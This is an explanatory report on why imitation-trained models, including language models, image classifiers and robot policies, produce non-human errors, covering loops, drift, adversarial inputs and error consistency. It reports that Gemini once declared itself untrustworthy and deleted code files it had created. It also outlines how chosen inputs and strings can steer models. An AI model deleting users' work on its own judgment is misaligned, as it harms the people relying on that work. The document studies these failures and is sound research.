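One proposed remedy, from the 2019 paper, is to learn policies for many guesses about which inputs matter, then test the guesses by acting in the environment. This worked in simplified settings where the researchers had deliberately added a misleading cue. Another remedy, from Pfrommer and colleagues, is to choose the starting situation in order to find out which inputs to hide from the imitator. They tested this on two simple control tasks.

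### Forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested what happens when someone pushes an imitator off its usual path. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The pickup and dropoff points came from real taxi rides, but the models were copying an algorithm rather than taxi drivers, because the researchers computed the routes themselves. They used shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

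Without interference, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid. The researchers then gave each turn a fixed chance of a detour, which replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the model could still reach the destination. They ran a similar test on two models that had learned the board game Othello, one from championship games between people and the other from randomly generated games. The table shows the share of routes or games that remained valid.

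| Training data | No detours | 1% chance per move | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, shortest paths with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

A single detour seems to have been enough to break the shortest-path model. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one, which is about the share of rides that failed. These models also failed in a way a lost human driver would not, by giving directions along streets that don't exist.

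The Othello results are more relevant to imitating people because human champions played the games. As Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, random players also make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games cover a wider range of positions. This fits the theory of compounding error, in which skilled demonstrators leave gaps in the data because they rarely need to recover from mistakes. The taxi comparison is harder to interpret because the random-walk model had about thirty times as many training routes as the shortest-path model and many more parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, though, since the model trained with simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk model but just as fragile as the smallest one.

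Even the random-walk model failed on about a quarter of rides when the chance of a detour rose to 75%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had learned a coherent map of the city. The maps they reconstructed from each model's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity and concluded instead that the model had an accurate map and used it. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to represent the taxi at another intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

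The model failed because it sometimes lost track of its position on the map. Individual detours did no special harm, but repeated ones left it far from its destination after many turns, a situation that was rare in training. In one test, 5.4% of situations came after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go, compared with 0.1% in training. In such situations, the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The model then chose turns that would have been legal elsewhere. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the model's success rate on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

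Changing the network's shape also helped. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improved results on the taxi task, while making the layers wider barely helped. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, a random-walk model with the same number of layers but less than a quarter of the width succeeded on 78% of the detour rides.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current intersection from the models' activity for only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other, and both models almost never completed the hard detour test.

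## Why do language models sometimes produce text no person would write?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word). A separate *decoding* procedure then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Non-human text can come from wrong probabilities, from a decoding procedure that chooses poorly from good ones, or from hardware or software errors that corrupt them.

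If a model's probabilities matched human writing exactly, and decoding drew each token at random according to them, the output would be statistically indistinguishable from human text. So when a model sampled this way on working hardware produces non-human text, the error comes from what the model learned.

### The most probable text

Picking the most probable token every time does not necessarily prevent unnatural text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared several decoding procedures using GPT-2 Large, a language model from OpenAI. With each procedure, the model continued the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens.

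A language model continued an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With *beam search*, which tracks several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable text overall, it soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With plain random sampling, it produced gibberish about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages that end in a loop |
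|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Most probable token every time (greedy decoding) | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Plain random sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling at 95% (explained below) | 13.1 | 0.4% |

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12.4 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about twelve equally likely tokens. Human text is much less predictable than the output of greedy decoding and more predictable than the output of random sampling.

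A biased coin shows why the most probable text isn't typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we flip it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10^28 sequences with 60 heads, so in practice we get roughly 60 heads and never 100. A program that guesses the likelier side each time is right as often as possible, but it always writes 100 heads.

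Greedy decoding does the same with words, so even a perfect imitator would produce unnaturally predictable text. Searching harder for the most probable text doesn't help. When Holtzman and colleagues ran beam search with 64 or more candidates, the most probable continuation was to stop immediately. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, which would keep human writing away from the most predictable wording. The coin example shows that greedy decoding would produce more predictable text than people do even without this habit, but it doesn't explain why the text repeats itself instead of just being dull.

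### How a loop sustains itself

Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase repeats, the model gives a higher probability to another repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly generated ones.

To see how this can happen, suppose one document in a thousand consists of one sentence repeated throughout. In all other documents, writers repeat the sentence they have just written 1% of the time.

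1. After the first sentence, the chance that the next one repeats it is about 1.1%.
2. Suppose it does. A repetition is a hundred times more likely in a repetitive document, so the chance that this is such a document rises from 0.1% to 9%. The chance of another repetition is now 10%.
3. After a second repetition, the chance of another is 91%, and after a third it is 99.9%. From then on, even random sampling will rarely break the loop.

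Even a perfect predictor of human-written documents would keep repeating a sentence that had already appeared four times, because a person who has written the same sentence four times is probably doing it on purpose. People don't repeat themselves this way by accident, as a program can.

A small experiment supports this explanation. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained a transformer to find its way through simple networks of connected points. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of repeating a loop rose toward 1 as the loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

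### Drifting into noise

Random sampling avoids most loops, but it leads to another case of compounding error, in which the entropy per word rises as the generated text gets longer. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long outputs. The two numbers would be equal for a perfect imitator. Three other models showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps.

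A flaw that barely raises a model's loss can still affect much of the text it writes. Braverman and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that imitates people perfectly, except that at each word it has a 1-in-T chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text, where T is the length of the text in words. If T is 1,000, the flaw adds at most about 1 nat to the loss over a whole human document, or 0.001 nats per word. But about 63% of the texts the model writes switch to random words, and on average 37% of the words are random.

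They also prove that calibration can remove the drift without making the model a worse predictor. The method takes the probability p that the model gives to a complete text and replaces it with

p^(1 + a) / Z

where a is a single adjustable number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive a favors texts that were already probable. Engineers choose the a with the lowest loss on human text. Since a = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the best a can't increase the loss. At the lowest point, the average log probability of the model's own texts also has to equal that of human texts, because the difference between them is what determines the slope of the loss. The entropy of the generated text then matches the loss.

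Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. Braverman and colleagues therefore tested a version that needs less computation, which adjusts each word's probability by how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. This lowered the perplexity of text from a small older network by almost 20 points.

Larger models still drift. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the drift in base models with about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. On encyclopedia articles and stories, large models drifted almost as fast as small ones. On programming problems, the drift shrank moderately with size.

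Their explanation is that a model goes off course after generating something it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating such an item falls with the amount of training data m as m^(1/α − 1). For code, they measured an α of 1.5, so a thousand times more data should make this chance ten times smaller. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data helps little, because it keeps bringing in new rare items. At an exponent of −0.1, typical of their text results, a tenfold improvement would take ten billion times more data. They tested only three datasets, so the link between α and how often models go off course is still tentative.

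Developers usually deal with the drift by excluding improbable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues' *nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and samples only from those. The cutoff matters because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens can together have a substantial probability. If 1% of the probability at each step went to tokens that made no sense, 87% of 200-token passages would contain at least one. Text generated with nucleus sampling had perplexity close to that of human text and few repetitive loops, and it scored best on a measure that combined human ratings with statistics.

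The procedure also excludes words that people sometimes use. If people choose a token outside the 95% set one time in twenty, the procedure could produce only about one in 28,000 human passages of 200 tokens. Strictly speaking, the imitation loss is then infinite. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the *temperature* (a setting that controls how random the choices are) and training a model to follow instructions both reduce entropy but raise the loss. The largest instruction-trained models now have too little entropy. The full set of answers covers less of what people write, even though each answer may look more human.

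### Tokens missing from training

Some strange output comes from tokens the model has learned almost nothing about. Before training a language model, developers build its list of tokens with a separate program, often using different text. A string common enough in that text to get its own token may be almost absent from the model's training text. Because the token is so rare in training, the model's failure to learn it barely affects the loss.

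The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed it as an under-trained token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reused GPT-2's token list, but not in GPT-2 itself. They think this is because the newer models were trained on text less like the text used to create the list. Including such tokens in the input can lead to garbled or made-up answers.

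Land and Bartolo look for these tokens in the model's parameters. Each token has its own row of numbers, and training changes that row only slightly if the token rarely appears. They pick the 2% of tokens that look least trained and give the model repetitive prompts that would make any normal token easy to predict. If the model's probability for a token always stays below 1%, they count it as confirmed to be under-trained. A person could copy an unfamiliar string letter by letter, so failing to repeat one is a clear non-human error.

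Confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a model's list. Size doesn't prevent the problem, but matching the data seems to help. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model whose token list came from its own training data, had only 10 confirmed tokens, while the larger Qwen1.5 32B had 2,450. The search also works as a warning system, since developers can find most of these tokens before anyone types them. (The next section covers inputs that someone chooses in order to make a model fail.)

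### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less common as models and training data improved, but returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Pipis and colleagues tested several open models on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of answers, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

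The most informative comparison is between a student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, and the teacher it learned to imitate, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its answers, while the teacher looped in only 4%. A perfect copy would loop as rarely as the teacher, and decoding was the same for both, so the difference points to errors in what the student learned.

One such error occurs when a model splits probability among options it can't distinguish. Suppose a teacher makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. Making progress means choosing the right path out of five, but the student model trained to imitate the teacher can't identify that path. The student minimizes its loss by giving each path a 14% probability and going back a 30% probability. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, then always goes back, although the teacher usually moves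 forward. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this error in their networks of connected points. With greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, while picking a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

More randomness breaks such loops but doesn't correct the wrong probabilities. In a version of the task where the teacher sometimes explored other paths, the model at normal temperature needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

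In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. The worst model looped on 62% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% when they reasoned before answering, and on none of the problems from two standard benchmarks.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. However, their results differ by model family. Looping fell from 62% to 50% as size rose from 7 to 32 billion parameters among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but stayed near 30% among the Qwen3 reasoning models. Greater size may reduce looping mainly when a small model has trouble copying a much stronger one.

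They also found that the meaning starts repeating before the wording does. The model makes the same attempt in different words, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait", and only later repeats itself exactly. Loops of whole sentences were rare in base models. Qwen3-8B's base model had them on 1.7% of problems and the reasoning version on 10.4%, so later training seems to cause much of this kind of looping. Loops of digits were common in both.

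### Gemini's loops and Claude's stray characters

Commercial products have had similar failures. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* (2025), users reported that Google's Gemini repeatedly made self-loathing statements between June and early August 2025. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini failed to fix a coding bug and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and "all possible and impossible universes". It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. A frustrated programmer might well write something like the first insult, but would be unlikely to repeat it so many times.

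*Google is fixing a bug* (Engadget, 2025) reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the Gemini problem an "annoying infinite looping bug". Google DeepMind told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had already partly addressed it (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*). Kilpatrick's description fits the output, but we can't tell from it whether the cause was in the model or in the decoding. When a model controls software, the consequences can go beyond odd text. Engadget describes a June case in which Gemini declared that it could no longer be trusted and then deleted the code files it had created.

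Loops can also be expensive. In *Gemini 2.5 Model Bug Causing Massive Bills* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complained that Gemini 2.5 Flash often repeated a line-break code until it reached the 65,536-token limit, and the customer had to pay for every token.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces Claude's failures in the summer of 2025 to faults in the systems that run the models. On August 25, engineers installed a faulty configuration on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. Others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

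A second bug affected decoding. Claude uses nucleus sampling, typically with a threshold of 99% or 99.9%, and the servers used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Because of a compiler error, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The method gave correct results on ordinary processors, which helped show that the model wasn't at fault.

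Anthropic's usual evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes." A model can produce a stray Thai word and still get the answer right, so a good test score doesn't rule out occasional non-human output. Cao and colleagues describe the opposite in base models, where one rare token can spoil everything after it.

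## Can chosen inputs push an imitator outside human behavior?

Language models can produce loops and gibberish without anyone intending it, but people can also look for inputs that make a model fail. These are called *adversarial inputs*, and they often wouldn't mislead a person.

Researchers have studied this question most in image classifiers. Christiano pointed out that these are imitators, because they learn from labels people gave to pictures. Here the picture is the situation and the label is the action. For a clear photograph of a panda, the human behavioral range contains "panda", perhaps "bear", and little else. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the brightness in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A person sees no difference, but the classifier labeled the new picture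 a gibbon.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest kind of classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it answers "panda", and otherwise "gibbon". Suppose someone shifts every number by a small amount ε, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Every shift then pushes the total toward "gibbon". If the picture has n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, the total falls by

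ε × m × n

Larger pictures have more numbers, so the total can fall further even though no single number changes by more than ε.

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the total is the log odds of "panda" (the natural logarithm of the probability of "panda" divided by the probability of "gibbon"). Changing every number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6. If the probability of "panda" was 99% before, it falls to 20%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.016, which leaves the probability at 99%.

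Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see the change but still read the digits easily. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of digits changed in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Changing the classifier's answer produces an error only if the right answer stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, works out when this happens for linear classifiers. It can happen when a picture is closer to the classifier's dividing line than to the true one, or when the two lines run in such different directions that a step across the first hardly approaches the second. For an imitator, the true line is the one the human labelers would draw.

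The linear explanation fits deep networks less well. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers design these networks to be almost linear so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by computing exactly where a network's output stops being linear between a picture and its adversarial version. The two pictures were in different linear regions, and the path between them was much less linear than a path in a random direction. Many small changes can still add up in such a network, but not as simply as the formula describes.

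### Features that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the cause in the data instead. It defines a *feature* as any number computed from a picture, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of label × feature is above zero, meaning it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every picture. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary pictures, but small changes to them can make it point to the wrong label.

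Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful. If an invisible pattern predicts "cat" as well as whiskers do, the classifier has no reason to prefer the whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took a picture, such as a dog, and changed it slightly until the classifier labeled it as another class, such as "cat".
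3. They put the changed picture into a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the new set looks like a collection of mislabeled pictures.
4. They trained a second classifier on the new set alone, then tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

When they chose the wrong classes at random, the second classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they replaced each class with the same wrong class every time, so all dogs might become cats. A person who studied these pictures would learn only to call dogs cats, but the classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from something people don't use.

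They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a classifier that already resisted adversarial changes. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that also resisted such changes well. The theory also helps explain why a picture that fools one network often fools others, since networks that learn from similar data probably find the same invisible patterns.

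An imitator can therefore agree with its demonstrators on nearly every ordinary picture while relying on evidence they never considered. Allshire and colleagues' box-folding robot similarly relied on accidental differences between recordings.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features, and cite examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without using such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples *adversarial bugs* and describes them as blind spots in one particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

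*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If that is right, adversarial changes might have some effect on people too.

### Do the same pictures affect people?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns. The participants had to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Some of the pictures contained changes designed to make ten neural networks choose the wrong answer. The changes were large enough to see, shifting brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255. As a control, the researchers added the same pattern of changes upside down, which hardly affected networks.

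People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, then have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the networks' answer more often than chance. People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, using an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial pictures than on the upside-down controls (95% confidence interval). When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%, respectively. The researchers note that changes this large might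 simply have hidden important parts of the animal.

They then ran three experiments with smaller changes, no time limit and nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side. In one experiment, one version might be altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", although the picture showed neither. Participants chose which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Across the three experiments, participants chose the version the networks would have chosen about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

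The effect on people was much weaker than on networks. With changes of only 2 brightness levels, people chose the expected version in 52% of trials, while a neural network that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures did so in 85.3%. If we subtract the 50% expected from guessing, the effect on the network was more than ten times as large. Having people choose between two versions also makes them look more susceptible than they are in ordinary life, because neither answer required them to misidentify anything. When they had to classify a single picture, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

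Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict a machine's mistakes. In eight experiments with 1,800 participants, they usually told people that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess what those were. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labeled as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob labeled "bagel". Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants still agreed with the network more often than chance.

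Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed these results and found much weaker agreement between people and the network. With 48 labels, guessing gives about one match in 48 pictures, so Zhou and Firestone counted participants with two or more matches as agreeing with the network more than chance would predict. They also counted half of those with exactly one match. By this method, 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing. On average, participants matched the network on only about 10% of pictures, and none matched it on half of them.

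Dujmović and colleagues repeated the test with harder alternatives. One pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labeled it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. People could choose from "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange shape. With these harder alternatives, people's agreement with the network was close to chance. People seem to have been making educated guesses from colors and simple shapes.

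| Pictures and task | People's agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, 2 labels (Zhou and Firestone) | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels (Zhou and Firestone) | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static, choice of 8 (Zhou and Firestone) | 29% | 12.5% |
| Slightly changed digits, 9 labels (Zhou and Firestone) | 16% | 11% |
| Abstract patterns, 4 similar labels (Dujmović and colleagues) | 28.5% | 25% |
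| Photographs changed by 2 brightness levels, choice of 2 (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 52% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone partly defend the networks, arguing that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label from its list. This explains the abstract patterns well, because no label is right for them. It doesn't explain the misclassified panda, because "panda" was on the list.

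They doubt that people could see a gibbon in that picture even if forced to choose. They suggest that the cause may be the limits of human eyesight, not a difference in how people and networks recognize objects. That could well be true, but "gibbon" would still be a non-human error, because the imitator would be reacting to details that its demonstrators couldn't see.

### Robots and moved cameras

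When an imitator controls a robot, much more ordinary changes can cause failures. Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, where many policies succeed more than 90% of the time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such policies after changing one aspect of the simulation at a time, such as the outside camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, or the number and placement of objects. The table shows success rates for five of the policies.

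| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% |

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because its view stays much the same when someone moves the outside camera. After the outside camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with both cameras succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

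A low success rate doesn't show that the errors were non-human, because a person steering the robot using a camera that had been moved might also fumble at first. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes stranger failures. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and grasped the air. When they put alphabet soup there, the robot picked up the soup. It also made almost the same movements when the instruction was a random string of letters. A person who had fetched the dressing many times might fetch it again after an unreadable instruction, but would notice that the bottle was gone.

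These failures suggest that the policies had largely memorized movements for familiar scenes. LIBERO encourages this because its test tasks are its training tasks with objects moved so slightly that people can hardly see the difference. In *LIBERO-PRO*, success rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. The newer π0.5 still partly worked up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time after objects changed position, compared with 0% for the other two.

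Fei and colleagues similarly found that several policies performed well with extra objects in the scene but failed when the target object moved. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well without an instruction as with one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to keep fetching the original object.

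Newer policies do much better on some of these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a policy trained on the official demonstrations, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. From a different starting pose, the new policy succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for π0. According to the paper, the method alone doesn't solve changes in camera angle or large rearrangements of objects. The weakness therefore isn't inherent to imitation, but a policy that handles one kind of change well may handle another badly.

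The researchers did not search for the most damaging changes in these experiments. Someone who picked the worst of the tested camera positions could make a policy fail at least as often as it did on average. All of the tests took place in simulation, so they don't show how often real robots would fail.

### Text that means nothing to people

A chosen string of characters that means nothing to a person can change what a language model writes next, and sometimes steer it toward a particular kind of output. Unlike a tiny change to a picture, the string is visible, but a person would probably ignore it or ask what it meant.

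Every token in such a string can be common, with only the combination being new. This differs from "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that causes trouble because it appeared so rarely in training.

The resulting text can be a non-human error even if it is fluent and looks entirely human, because the human behavioral range depends on the situation. A sensible paragraph is outside that range if no person would have written it in reply to that input. Someone who read only the output might notice nothing wrong, whereas a loop or gibberish would be obvious.

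### Why the average loss misses these inputs

An imitator can have all these weaknesses and still have a very low imitation loss, because the loss weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a false front, because they work well on natural pictures but fail on pictures that are very improbable in the data.

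The linear example shows how improbable such failures can be under random testing. Suppose engineers tested that classifier by randomly raising or lowering every number in the panda picture by 0.004. The answer would flip only if the total fell by at least 4.6 of the possible 6, which requires about 88% of the 150,000 changes to be in the right direction. This would happen in fewer than one in 10^20,000 tests. The engineers would never see a failure, but someone who knew the weights could produce one immediately.

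A low average loss barely limits what the imitator does with such inputs, as with other rare situations. If a robot's recordings all come from one camera position, the loss doesn't limit its behavior at all when the camera is anywhere else.

Adding random noise during training has the same weakness, since random changes rarely resemble the harmful ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy digits, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. *Adversarial training* instead searches for harmful changes during training and trains the network to classify the changed pictures correctly. It reduced the error rate on such pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

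Adversarial training replaces the average over ordinary inputs with an average over the worst permitted version of each input. This measures what the ordinary loss misses, but engineers have to decide in advance which changes to permit. A classifier that resists small changes to pixels may still fail when the camera moves. (Later sections consider whether larger models are more robust and whether monitors can detect unusual inputs.)

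An attacker also controls how often the imitator receives a bad input. A certain picture might almost never occur naturally, and the imitator's mistake on it might add nothing measurable to the loss. But someone who finds the picture can send it a million times, and the imitator can make the same mistake each time.

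## How closely do an imitator's everyday mistakes match human ones?

Imitators also make mistakes on ordinary inputs that weren't chosen to mislead them, and so do people. An accuracy score doesn't show whether they make mistakes on the same inputs, because two systems can both be 90% accurate and never get the same item wrong.

### Measuring whether errors coincide

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure called *error consistency*. Two systems classify the same pictures, and the researchers count how often both are right or both are wrong. Accurate systems agree often even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance. If the first system is right with probability p and the second with probability q, then

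chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Error consistency is *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's judgments:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two systems each get 900 of 1,000 pictures right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If both systems get the same 50 pictures wrong, each also gets another 50 wrong that the other gets right. They then agree on 900 pictures (850 that both get right and 50 that both get wrong), and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. If they shared all 100 errors, kappa would be 1. If they shared only 10, the number expected by chance, it would be 0, and if they shared none, it would be about −0.11.

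Kappa is based only on whether each answer was right. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network labels it a teapot, that counts as agreement. A kappa score, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether a network's wrong answers are ones a person would give.

### People and image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks. In the largest experiment, ten people and the networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The last column of the table converts each kappa into the example above, with two systems that each make 100 errors in 1,000 pictures. (The real accuracies were different.)

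| Pair | Kappa | Shared errors out of 100 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 | 40 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 | 17 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 | 16 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 | 16 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 74 |
| Chance | 0 | 10 |

People don't agree with each other especially well, so an imitator could have a kappa of only about 0.33 with a person and still match that person as well as another human would. The networks agreed with people much less than that, but they agreed closely with one another. CORnet-S's designers modeled it on the primate visual system, and it predicts the activity of real neurons well, yet its errors were nearly the same as those of an ordinary network.

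The networks' agreement with people was also close to chance on line drawings, but clearly better on silhouettes. (A later section considers whether it improves as models grow.)

These results are limited evidence about imitation because nobody trained the networks to reproduce the participants' mistakes. The networks learned from labels on ordinary photographs, and those labels mostly record what a picture shows rather than the mistakes hurried viewers make. The test pictures were also unlike the training data. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. To find out whether an imitator can learn human mistakes, we need one whose training data contains them.

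### Maia and the strong engines

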